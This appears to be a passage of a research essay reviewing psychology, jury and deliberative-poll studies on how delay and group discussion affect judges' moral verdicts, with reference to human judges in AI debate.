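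It is less clear that the calmer answer is better. A player who rejects an insulting offer may be enforcing a norm of fairness she would still endorse after any amount of thought, and a ten-minute delay may only make the money more attractive. Bob's case in the kidney debate depends partly on indignation at a broken promise. If he loses votes after a delay, the lab still has to find out whether the indignation was excessive or the judges stopped caring.

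*Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* shows that a pause can also make people more punitive. Players in a cooperation game could pay to punish a partner who had taken advantage of them. In the second experiment, with 508 people, some had to wait and deliberate before deciding, and they punished uncooperative partners more than those who decided at once did. In a further experiment, players punished less when told to consider their own interests than when told to consider fairness. A lab that tells its judges what to think about while they wait therefore influences their verdicts, and should test more than one set of instructions.

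### Persuasion after a month

A week's delay may be long enough for judges' anger to fade but too short for a skilful debater's influence to wear off, because people can remain persuaded by a conversation with an AI for much longer than a week. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), more than 2,000 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a version of GPT-4 then argued against it over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was as large two months later.

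Political persuasion seems to fade more. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran experiments with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues. When they contacted some participants again a month later, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Suppose a debater's influence fades by the same proportion each day and 40% of it remains after 30 days. The share left after *t* days is then 0.4^(*t*/30), or 97% after one day and 81% after a week. If most of the fading happens in the first few days, a week removes more than this. Either way, the lab would wait a long time for a small correction. Both debaters are also persuading the judge, so a delay changes the result only if one side's influence fades faster than the other's.

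We can't tell whether the effect on conspiracy beliefs lasted because the model's evidence was accurate. Costello and colleagues had a professional fact-checker examine a sample of the model's claims, and nearly all were true. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. But the two projects differed in topic, country and method, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of accuracy. Testing this would require randomly assigning people true or misleading arguments on the same question and asking them again a month later. If the effects of the misleading arguments faded faster, delay would be a much better proxy for a considered verdict than the present evidence suggests.

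### Opinions people never held

A change of view can last even when no argument caused it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) asked people for their opinions on political issues and secretly changed some of their answers to the opposite position. They then asked everyone to confirm their answers and some people to explain them as well. Psychologists call it choice blindness when people accept such a switch without noticing. In the first experiment, the 140 participants corrected only about half of the altered answers.

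When participants rated the same issues a week later, their views had moved towards the false answers, which they had never given. The shift was considerably larger among those who had explained these answers, apparently because they had persuaded themselves by inventing reasons. A second experiment with 232 people gave the same result.

This is a problem for a lab that asks judges to write down their reasons at every reading, because writing them may make a judge stick to an accidental verdict. Suppose the judge votes for Bob because of the six Christmases, but when the form asks why, she writes that the hospital made a promise. A week later she remembers herself as someone who thinks promises are decisive, and she votes for Bob again. The lab could measure this effect by asking a random half of its judges for reasons at the first reading and comparing how often each half changes its vote.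 It could also have some judges give no verdict until after the wait, so that they have no earlier answer to defend.

How much a lab can learn from a lasting change of mind depends on how quickly the effects of other causes fade. Suppose a judge changes her mind during a debate, and the lab thinks it equally likely that a good reason or a passing burst of anger moved her. If 90% of reasoned changes last a week and only 10% of angry ones do, the probability that a lasting change was reasoned is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the alternative to a good reason is instead a misleading argument whose effects last a week 80% of the time, the probability is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, barely above the 50% the lab started with.

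These survival rates are invented, but the calculation shows that a change's survival is good evidence against causes that fade quickly, such as mood, but poor evidence against a persuasive falsehood. A change that disappears is also ambiguous, because the judge may have seen through a bad argument or forgotten a good one.

### Twenty minutes to check an answer

A lab might get more from a delay if the judge spent it looking for information. Recchia and colleagues tested this in the *Confirmation Bias* experiment mentioned earlier, using questions with known answers. They paid 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each on surgery, contract law, the law of evidence and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first gave a probability for each. They then saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which they knew was usually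 but not always right, and gave new probabilities. Finally, they researched the question online for about twenty minutes and gave their final probabilities.

On average, the research roughly doubled the odds people gave to the correct answer, which would take someone from 60% confidence to about 75%. But when the AI was wrong, the research made people more confident in its wrong answer, although they moved towards it less than they did when it was right. By the end, they favoured the correct answer on 73% to 74% of questions. The AI was right on 75%, so they would have done about as well by accepting its answer every time, without some sixteen hours of research.

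Participants' own explanations suggest that many became more confident because they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. This was only weak evidence that the AI was right, because a layperson checking a point of surgery for twenty minutes would probably not find a mistake even if there were one. Recchia and colleagues gave half the participants a list of research questions, written by the same AI, to help them test its answer, but the list did not improve their accuracy. For the answers the AI had got wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

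No group waited twenty minutes without doing research, so the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of searching. The participants also saw a single answer from a source they had reason to trust, while a debate judge sees two opposing answers. She could still fall into the same habit once she leans towards one side. When Corral and Rutchick gave people equal numbers of arguments for and against the usual verdict, people ticked more of the arguments for it. In the first experiment, they ticked an average of 2.1 arguments for the verdict and 1.6 against it.

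If a lab gives judges a day or a week, it could ask them to spend part of that time looking for the strongest objection to the verdict they favour. It should first test this on factual debates with known answers, comparing these judges with a second group that waits without a task and a third that researches freely. The most important comparison is among judges whose first verdict was wrong. A procedure that makes everybody more confident can still raise average accuracy when most first verdicts are right, but in a moral debate the lab cannot know whether they are.

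## Discussion before voting: laboratory groups and juries

When Recchia's freelancers checked an AI system's wrong answers on their own, they tended to become more confident in those answers. A judge who discusses the kidney debate with four colleagues may learn something from them that she would not have found alone. But she may also feel pressure to agree with them, and if she changes her mind, we cannot tell from her final vote whether she was persuaded by their reasons or swayed by how many of them held the same view.

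### What other judges can add

Discussion is most clearly useful when somebody can demonstrate that an answer is right, because a group then needs only one member who sees the solution and can explain it. Moshman and Geil (1998) gave students a logic puzzle in which they chose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Only 9% of individuals solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

Discussion can also improve estimates. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) had 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires estimate figures such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the whole crowd's individual answers. Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds* cites a 2025 follow-up that attributes the benefit to groups breaking a problem into parts.

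Moral questions are only partly like this. In her doctoral thesis, Keshmirian and the philosopher Sofia Bonicalzi argue that moral questions share features with both mathematical problems, where one member can prove the others wrong, and matters of taste, where nobody can. In the kidney debate, a judge who has worked on a dialysis ward can correct a colleague's belief about how long transplants last, but she can't prove that a promise to someone in a queue outweighs ten years of life.

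Groups also tend not to use what only one member knows. Stasser and Titus (1985) gave the members of each group different sets of facts about the candidates in a student election. Groups often missed the best candidate, although their members together had enough information to identify him, because they mostly discussed facts that everyone already had. Judges who have all read the same debate share its arguments, so their discussion is most likely to leave out the useful knowledge that individual judges could add from elsewhere.

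### Wrong answers about a line

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested how people respond when everybody else is plainly wrong. He asked groups of college students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one student in each group were working for him, and on 12 of 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. People who judged the lines alone were right more than 99% of the time. The 123 students who heard the wrong answers first went along with about 37% of them. About a quarter of these students never gave in, and Asch objected to reading his work as a study of submission alone.

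A student might repeat the group's answer about a line's length because she takes it as evidence, or because she doesn't want to stand out. Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, called the first informational influence and the second normative influence, and tried to separate them. Each of their 101 students faced misleading answers from three other people on 24 trials. Some students sat with the others and spoke aloud. The rest sat behind partitions and pressed buttons, believing that the lights on their panels showed what three other students had chosen.

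| Situation | Average errors out of 24 | Share of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 7.1 | 30% |
| Anonymous | 5.9 | 25% |
| Anonymous, with a prize for the most accurate groups | 12.5 | 52% |
| Face to face, after writing down one's own answer | 1.7 to 2.5 | 7% to 11% |
| Anonymous, after writing down one's own answer | 1.4 | 6% |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may have come from students treating the other answers as evidence, though Deutsch and Gerard admit that many students did not realise they were anonymous. Although the prize rewarded accuracy, students who could win theatre tickets for their group made twice as many errors, and seven of the 15 mentioned feeling obliged to the others. A lab that pays its judges as a team to make them careful could also end up with more errors.

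Following the group was reasonable, given what the students believed. Suppose four people each misread a line 1% of the time, independently. If one of them disagrees with the other three, the chance that she is wrong is nearly 10,000 times the chance that all three of them are. The reasoning failed in the laboratory because the other answers were not independent. The judges' views in a discussion of the kidney debate may not be independent either, if the second judge to speak has adjusted her view to the first, or if all five are too easily swayed by a closing image.

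### Why like-minded groups go further

Discussion pulls dissenters towards the majority, and it can also move the majority beyond its starting position. Sunstein (2000), in *Deliberative Trouble?*, describes group polarization as a predictable move towards a more extreme position in the direction that members already favoured. He distinguishes the group's joint decision from the views its members give anonymously afterwards, since either can shift.

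The joint decision can become more extreme without anyone changing her mind. Suppose 60% of judges favour the woman, and a lab draws panels of five at random and takes a majority vote in each. The woman will win 68% of the time. A researcher who compared the panels' verdicts with individual verdicts would find a shift of eight points, even if the judges had never spoken. To detect a change in what people think, the researcher has to compare each judge's private votes before and after the discussion.

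One explanation of polarization is that groups hear a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose there are five good arguments for each patient, and three judges lean towards the woman. Each judge has thought of three arguments for the woman and one for the man. Together they have thought of all five arguments for the woman, but they all thought of the same one for the man. After talking, each judge knows five arguments for the woman and one for the man. The judges have responded sensibly to everything they heard, but they are now further from the even balance they would see if they knew all ten arguments.

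The other main explanation is social comparison. A judge may think she cares more than most people about saving lives. When she finds that her colleagues care just as much, she takes a more extreme position to stay ahead of them, or at least moves with them to avoid seeming lukewarm. Sunstein (2002), in *On a Danger of Deliberative Democracy*, adds that agreement makes people more confident, and confident people tend to take more extreme positions. He cites experiments in which people's views became more extreme merely because they learned that others shared them.

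Isenberg's 1986 review of the experiments found support for both main explanations, persuasive arguments and social comparison, with persuasive arguments usually having the larger effect. AI debate should weaken that effect, because each patient has a debater whose task is to supply the missing arguments. But debate doesn't address social comparison, and the judges may still repeat to each other only the arguments that persuaded them.

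In the best-known experiment with political groups, people discussed issues without anyone to argue the other side. Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, assembled 63 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. The participants met in ten groups of about six, each drawn from a single city, and discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Those from Boulder became more liberal on all three issues, and those from Colorado Springs became more conservative. Members of the same group also came to agree with each other more.

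*When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that even people's anonymous statements of opinion became more extreme and more alike. The change was therefore not just politeness, and it would have shown up in a private vote after discussion. But the two cities moved in opposite directions on the same questions, so it is hard to believe that both were approaching what they would think after hearing everything.

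### Moral dilemmas judged together

Groups that disagree at the start behave differently. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments with audiences at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires (3,288 people analysed) and a TED conference in Vancouver (582). People rated acts from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable). One act came from a version of the story about the brother and sister in the delay experiments. In another, parents smother their crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill the whole family. Groups of three then had two minutes to agree on a rating or record that they could not. The organisers told them there was no advantage in agreeing.

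In Buenos Aires, everyone then rated the acts again alone. The group's average opinion had become more extreme in 41.1% of the discussions and less extreme in 42.5%, and the moves towards the middle were larger. Groups were more likely to agree when the members with the highest and lowest ratings were unsure of themselves and the one in between was confident. The middle member's opinion also counted most towards the group's rating. Navajas and colleagues think the middle members acted as mediators.

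It isn't clear that mediation reveals what anyone would think on reflection. Suppose three people rate an act 0, 9 and 10. Their average is 6.3, but if the middle member prevails, they will agree on something near 9. If someone who rates the act 2 replaces her, the group will probably settle near 2, even though the other two members and their arguments are the same. If a lab rewarded debaters based on the agreed rating, their reward would depend partly on who happened to sit on the panel.

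Some of the movement lasted into the private ratings. In groups that agreed, the initial rating of the member at one extreme helped predict the revised rating of the member at the other, with a weight of 0.33. The weight was close to zero in groups that failed to agree and in artificial groups of people who had never talked. Reaching agreement may have moved members' ratings closer together, or the people who were open to persuasion may have been the ones who agreed. Members also gave their private ratings minutes after the group had written down its number, when they could easily repeat it.

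Keshmirian, Bahrami and Deroy found that people judged more permissively in groups, but the shift seemed to vanish as soon as they were alone. In their first experiment, 73 people judged 16 stories in which somebody breaks a moral rule for the greater good. In one, a journalist suppresses evidence that a foreign government ordered a murder, because publishing it would wreck a trade deal worth 10,000 jobs. Groups of four or five discussed half of the stories for up to three minutes each and had to agree on a rating from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 7 (totally acceptable). The odds of a more permissive rating were about 45% higher when people judged together than when they had judged alone. When they judged alone again, their ratings returned to where they had started, both for the stories they had discussed and for the others.

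The second experiment, with 70 people on Zoom, is less clear. The average rating was 3.87 when people judged alone, 4.11 in the group and 4.01 when they judged alone again. More than half of the increase remained, but the sample was too small to rule out either that the increase had disappeared or that it had lasted in full.

Keshmirian and her colleagues suggest that being in a group makes people less anxious about approving of a broken rule, and that the anxiety returns when they are alone. Their measurements count against the second part. Participants were less anxious after the group discussion than before it, but they were least anxious after the final private round, when they had become slightly less approving again. If lower anxiety made people more permissive, they should have been most approving in that round.

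Later studies disagree about whether groups shift towards the greater good. *Compromising on Moral Issues* (Germar, 2025) reports two preregistered studies of ten dilemmas in which participants rated whether each option was acceptable and whether it was morally required. Groups did not move towards the greater good. They rated both options as more acceptable and less strongly required, as people might when looking for a position they can all accept. They also moved towards the view most members already held, and this time the later private judgments did change. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* again reports more support for the greater good in groups, but attributes it to greater attention to consequences rather than weaker concern for moral rules. This explanation is more encouraging, since discussing a case may well remind people of consequences they had overlooked.

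Even when people privately change their judgment after a discussion, the arguments may not be the cause. Doerrenberg and Feldhaus (2023) studied a game in which players decide how much money to share. They found that taking part in a group decision affected what people later did alone, even if they had opposed the group's choice. They relate this to moral balancing, in which people make up for one act with another. A judge who thinks her panel wronged the man with the kidney might lean towards the older patient in the next case to compensate.

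Replacing people with models would not remove the problem. Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, found that groups of language models also judged such violations more acceptable than single models did.

### What happens in jury rooms

Juries are the closest thing in public life to a panel that hears two advocates and then must agree. In *The American Jury* (1966), Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first ballots of 225 criminal juries from interviews with jurors. The side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten. They compared deliberation to developing a photograph, which brings out a picture already on the film.

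This doesn't prove that the majority wore the others down, because evidence that strongly favours one side will produce both the early majority and the final verdict. The first ballot also doesn't necessarily show what jurors thought when they entered the room, because many juries talk before they vote. Sandys and Dillehay interviewed former jurors for a study published in 1995 and found that most juries had not voted immediately.

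Juries that take that vote early discuss the case differently from juries that take it late. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington (1983), in *Inside the Jury*, showed a filmed murder trial to 69 mock juries and recorded their discussions. In juries that voted at once, jurors then mostly argued for the verdict they had announced and brought up evidence that supported it. Other juries went through the evidence first, tried to agree on what had happened, and voted late. They took longer and reviewed the evidence more thoroughly. But the juries chose their own approach, so harder-working juries may have been more inclined to put off the vote. A lab could test this with its own judges by randomly assigning panels to vote early or late and comparing how many of the flaws it has planted in the debates each panel notices.

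Discussion can also favour one side regardless of that side's merits. Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, studied more than 500 mock juries, with over 3,000 members in total, setting punitive damages against companies. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had chosen beforehand. In 27% of cases, according to Sunstein, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had started with. The researchers attribute this to a rhetorical asymmetry, in which a higher award is easier to argue for than a lower one once a jury has decided to punish a company.

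*Deliberating about Dollars* reports that when jurors rated how severe the punishment should be, instead of naming a sum, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones, as group polarization would predict. When jurors set dollar awards, which were already erratic, discussion made them even less predictable. A lab that has judges talk to reduce noise should therefore choose the scale carefully.

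In criminal cases, discussion can favor leniency. MacCoun and Kerr (1988) found that evenly divided mock juries acquitted more often than they convicted when they had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, but not when they had only to decide which side was more likely to be right. The reasonable-doubt instruction gave jurors who favored acquittal the easier task. If a lab tells its judges to depart from the waiting list only for a compelling reason, Bob will have the same kind of advantage in every discussion.

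### Voting rules and their evidence

The easiest protection is a private vote before anyone speaks. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, writing down an answer first cut errors by around two-thirds or more, even when students wrote it on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away. Early votes also preserve the judges' independence. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them is right 84% of the time. If they all follow whoever speaks first, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

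But the students who stuck to what they had written had judged the lines correctly. A judge who has written down a bad verdict may also stick to it, like the people who defended political opinions they had never held. Early votes don't prevent people from changing their minds. Participants in the moral experiments by Navajas and by Keshmirian all recorded private ratings before they talked, and many still changed their minds.

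A private vote after discussion removes the need to please anyone when voting. Keshmirian's first experiment is the best evidence that this matters, because the group's rating and the members' own ratings diverged completely. In Colorado, a private vote would have made little difference. Nor does it help a judge who has stopped thinking about the case because everyone agreed. Researchers have mostly asked for the second opinion in the same session instead of some days later.

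The Delphi method replaces conversation with anonymous written rounds. Experts answer a question separately, a coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and sometimes the reasons, and the experts then revise. Dalkey and Helmer, who developed it at the RAND Corporation, described an early trial in 1963. Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American arms production by a given amount. The highest estimate was at first a hundred times the lowest, and by the end about twice the lowest. Nobody could check whether they had converged on the right number, and a lab that runs a moral debate has the same problem.

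Delphi did fairly well where researchers could check its accuracy. In Rowe and Wright's review of experiments, Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of individual answers in twelve studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one, again with two ties. Woudenberg (1991) was more critical, and argued that the agreement Delphi produces comes from the same pressure to conform that it is supposed to remove. A summary showing that an expert's answer is far from the median does put pressure on her, even if she is anonymous.

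The outcome therefore depends partly on what the coordinator sends the judges. In an experiment by Rowe and Wright (1996), forecasters changed their answers less when they received other people's reasons than when they received only statistics, but the changes they made after reading reasons tended to be improvements. For the kidney debate, this suggests circulating the judges' written reasons and withholding the vote count until the end. This would also be easier to arrange than a meeting, because the judges wouldn't have to be free at the same time. But they couldn't question each other, so a misunderstanding could last a whole round.

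Mixed panels directly address the problem of one-sided arguments. Sommers (2006) found that racially mixed mock juries deliberated longer, discussed more of the facts and made fewer factual mistakes than all-white ones. Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004) found that panel membership also matters among real judges, using three-judge panels in American federal appeals courts. In many areas of law, both Democratic and Republican appointees voted more in line with the party of the president who appointed them when both colleagues were also that party's appointees.

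A judge who dissents alone may give in to the majority. When Asch gave his students one partner who answered correctly, they followed the majority only about a quarter as often as when they faced it alone. A lab could use the first private votes to form panels of five, split three to two, so that nobody has to hold out alone. Sunstein warns that mixed groups tend to give the least weight to low-status members. A moderator might counter this by having everyone speak once before anyone speaks twice. Sunstein also notes that the moderated groups in deliberative polls do not systematically polarize.

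Whether to require consensus is harder to decide. Requiring it gives people a reason to endorse verdicts they don't believe, as Keshmirian's participants apparently did. But people can still influence each other without that requirement. Myers and Kaplan (1976) had mock jurors discuss traffic cases without having to agree. The jurors' private judgments still became harsher where the evidence of guilt was strong and more lenient where it was weak.

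Letting a group ignore its minority also has a drawback. Some of the mock juries in *Inside the Jury* needed only eight votes out of twelve. They finished sooner than juries that had to be unanimous, but members of small minorities participated less. A lab doesn't need a single verdict from each panel, because it can reward a debater less for winning three votes out of five than for winning all five. But it still needs the majority to listen to the minority. It could ask each panel to write a statement of the minority's case that the minority accepts as fair, before everyone votes in private.

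## Deliberative polls: field experiments on what people think after discussion

Deliberative polls combine several protections that laboratory groups and juries often lack, including mixed membership, a neutral moderator and a private final answer. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed them to find out what the public would think about an issue given the time and information to consider it properly. That aim is close to measuring considered verdicts. The polls usually concern public policy, but many policy questions, such as how many refugees a country should accept, are partly moral.

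### From the first survey to the last

In September 2019, a poll called America in One Room brought 526 registered voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) describe how it worked in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited a random sample from its national panel. Before reading anything, participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). They then received a briefing, checked by experts with opposing views, that gave the best arguments for and against each proposal.

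In Dallas the organisers randomly assigned people to groups of about 13. A trained moderator took each group through the arguments on both sides. The groups then agreed on questions for panels of experts with opposing views, and could send factual questions to neutral fact-checkers. Just before leaving, participants rated the same proposals again in a confidential questionnaire. A control group of 844 people answered both surveys without receiving the briefing or attending the weekend, so the organisers could subtract any change caused by the news.

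Several of these steps reduce conformity. The groups never voted, even by a show of hands, and had to agree only on their questions. The moderators had to keep their own views to themselves, and over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. Nobody had to reveal a final opinion to the others. But participants stayed in the same group all weekend and gave their last answers before leaving the building. Deutsch and Gerard found that people can still go along with a group when their answers are anonymous.

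### What changed in Dallas

Opinions moved a long way on some proposals, while the control group's barely moved. These are the average ratings from 0 to 10:

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer refugees | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.7 |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before applying to return | 3.3 → 2.4 | 7.9 → 5.3 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.8 → 3.5 | 2.7 → 1.4 |
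| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 → 6.3 | 3.3 → 2.6 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 7.2 → 8.6 | 4.2 → 6.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.9 | 3.5 → 3.0 |

On 26 of the 47 proposals, the parties had started far apart, with majorities on opposite sides and at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the scale. They moved significantly closer together than the control group on 20 of these, including the trade agreement, where they ended up on the same side. Participants who had started at 0 or 10 also moved inwards more than people in the control group who had started at the same extremes. This comparison is needed because people at the ends of the scale can move only inwards, so random answers alone would make them look more moderate.

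In the Colorado experiment described earlier, groups of like-minded people moved further apart from each other after discussing politics. The Dallas groups were mixed and had balanced materials, so their opposite result fits the explanation that one-sided arguments cause much of group polarization.

Some of the changes in opinion were not compromises between the parties. Democrats became less willing to turn refugees away, although this took them further from the Republicans' starting point. Both parties became less supportive of the savings bond. Democrats who turned against expensive proposals worried about the national debt, and some thought that a single minimum wage would not suit every region. These reasons bear on the merits of the proposals, as one would expect if people were weighing them.

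The shift on immigration is harder to interpret. The sample contained only registered voters, so it included no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented. These stories could have supplied facts that other voters lacked. They could also have made one side's case more vivid without adding to it, as Bob's six Christmases did.

### Ten months later

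In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020. They averaged each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into a single score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). Much of the change had reversed. Participants still differed slightly from where they started, but the long-term effect on policy opinions seemed to disappear when the researchers compared them with the control group.

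Fishkin and colleagues reply that this reversal does not undermine the method, because they want to know what people think while the arguments are fresh. Afterwards, memories fade and people return to their usual friends and news. That is a fair reply, but opinions would also revert if the weekend's social influence had worn off. A follow-up could test these explanations by sending a random half of the participants a written reminder of the arguments on both sides. The reminder should move their opinions back towards those they held at the end of the weekend if forgetting caused the reversal, but have little effect if the company of the group had mattered most.

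Effects on political engagement lasted better. After ten months, participants were more likely than the control group to think their political opinions worth listening to, and were following the election campaign more closely. More of them knew which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so they apparently learned it on their own.

In October 2020 Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged, which affected how they voted. But they estimate that the opinion changes in Dallas raised the average participant's chance of voting for Biden by only about two percentage points, or six among those with mildly liberal views. If everyone who switched went from Trump to Biden, about 12% of participants would have had to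 switch to produce the 24-point difference in the lead. The opinion changes therefore don't explain most of that difference.

Some of the voting gap between participants and the control group may have existed before the weekend in Dallas. Fishkin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the control group and used it to predict participants' votes from their answers before the event. The predictions were about right for most participants, and clearly underestimated support for Biden only among those with mildly liberal views. They also showed that the differences in background between the two groups stayed about the same from one survey to the next. This rules out uneven dropout as an explanation, but differences present from the start could still account for some of the gap.

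Later polls suggest that opinions sometimes last longer. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform covers more than 500 people who had discussed voting rules online. The lab surveyed them again about three months later:

| Position | Before | After | Three months later | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people released from prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
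| Do not let parties challenge voters' eligibility at the polls | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
| Make chief electoral officers non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |

The lab's summary includes only changes in policy opinions that still differed significantly from the control group's after three months, so it makes opinions look more durable than they were across the whole survey. Another poll brought together more than 400 first-time voters in July 2024. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* reports "some persistent opinion changes" from that poll but gives no figures.

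### Signs of social pressure in 21 polls

The analysis of 21 deliberative polls that defined a full-consideration attitude also provides the largest test of whether discussion distorts opinions. It covers 372 small groups and 139 policy issues, which combine into 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. For each pair, the researchers compared the group's attitudes before and after discussion on a scale from 0 to 1:

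| Pattern | How they measured it | Share of pairs showing it | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homogenization | The spread of attitudes (standard deviation) shrank | 59.5% | 0.013 |
| Polarization | The group's average moved towards the nearer end of the scale | 45.4% | −0.022 |
| Domination | The group's average moved towards the starting view of its male, better-educated or richer members | 44.7% to 48.5% | −0.015 to 0.008 |

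If discussion had no systematic effect on these patterns, each would appear about half the time. Groups converged slightly more often than that. The polarization figure is negative because groups moved towards the middle on average. This average shift was about as large as if five people in a group of twenty had each moved by 0.1. Better-off and worse-off members moved towards each other, and the better-off moved slightly further on each single measure of advantage.

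These results make it unlikely that most of the opinion change came from group pressure. They are much weaker evidence about the quality of the briefing. Suppose the briefing for a deliberative poll on kidney allocation leaves out the best argument for the man who has waited six years, and this moves everyone 0.1 towards the woman. Groups that already favoured her become more extreme, groups that favoured him become more moderate, and the spread within each group stays the same. With equal numbers of both kinds of group, the polarization figure would be zero. The other two measures would not show any systematic distortion either, even though every participant had moved in the wrong direction.

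The amount of change is also easy to overestimate. Individual attitudes in the 21 polls changed by 0.20 on average, counting moves in either direction. But the moral-dilemma ratings that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong collected a week apart changed by about 0.16 on the same scale, with no briefing or discussion. The comparison is rough, because most of the polls' measures combined several questions, which reduces noise. The change in a whole sample's average, which was 0.09, is a better measure because random changes by hundreds of people mostly cancel.

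### Separating persuasion from survey noise

Another team of political scientists found a way to separate persuasion from noise within small groups. They studied town-hall meetings about the American budget deficit, which a non-profit called AmericaSpeaks held in 19 cities on one day in June 2010. Nearly 3,000 people attended, and the organisers seated them at random at tables of about ten. Before and after the discussion, participants rated six ways of reducing the deficit, such as taxing the rich or cutting defence spending. The team treated each rating as a sum:

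rating = general left–right leaning + view of this proposal + random error

Persuasion means a change in someone's leaning or in her view of the proposal. Random seating lets researchers detect such changes across many people, even with only two ratings from each, because random errors in a person's answers are unrelated to who else is at her table. Suppose moderates' support for cutting benefits rises by 10 points at conservative tables and by 2 points at liberal ones. The 8-point difference must be due to the other people at the table.

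The team found that people moved towards the general leaning of their table. Group polarization would also have moved conservatives especially far to the right at conservative tables and liberals especially far to the left at liberal ones, but the team did not find this. People at the same table also changed their views of particular proposals in similar ways, which their general leanings could not explain. The team found similar results when it analysed a 2007 meeting about health care in California.

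The researchers regard this as persuasion by argument, partly because people who found the discussion informative tended to move towards proposals that their own side usually dislikes. They think conformity is unlikely because participants completed the final survey in private, though privacy doesn't rule it out.

Even if arguments caused all of the movement in opinion, its dependence on the table is a problem for anyone looking for considered verdicts. Two people with identical values and opinions could sit at different tables and leave with different views. If full reflection would lead both to the same verdict, at least one has not reached it. A lab could measure this effect by giving the same moral debate to many randomly chosen panels. If the panels' later private votes differ more than chance and their members' first votes would predict, the procedure partly rewards debaters for which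 panel they happened to get.

### The briefing without the discussion

Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, tested whether a deliberative poll does more than give people information. They surveyed a national sample of 2,000 adults in Tanzania, which had recently discovered large reserves of natural gas. Some watched an informational video, and others watched it and then spent two days in small-group discussions and question sessions with experts. Both groups learned similar amounts about gas policy, but only those who took part in the discussions changed their opinions measurably.

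In one question, respondents chose whether Tanzania should sell its gas to pay for things like roads and schools, or use most of it for cheap electricity. The Center for Global Development, the think tank that ran the study, reports that 62% of the control group preferred to sell, compared with 65% of people who had only seen the video and 76% of those who had also joined the discussions.

Supporters of deliberative polls often cite gains in knowledge as evidence that people changed their minds for good reasons. The Tanzanian result weakens that argument, because people who learned just as much without discussion kept their opinions. Discussion may have helped people see how the facts affected things they cared about, which a knowledge test would miss. But those who joined the discussions also heard the experts and spent much longer on the subject, so the experiment does not isolate the effect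 of talking to other citizens.

Sandefur and colleagues could rule out some kinds of social influence. They assigned participants and facilitators to groups at random, and found no movement towards the views of the facilitator, the men or the initial majority. In the American town halls, by contrast, the composition of the table mattered. Deference to the experts is harder to rule out. Support for paying gas revenue directly to households fell sharply after discussion, which brought participants closer to the policy elites surveyed separately. But ordinary citizens opposed fuel subsidies more than the elites did, and discussion strengthened that opposition.

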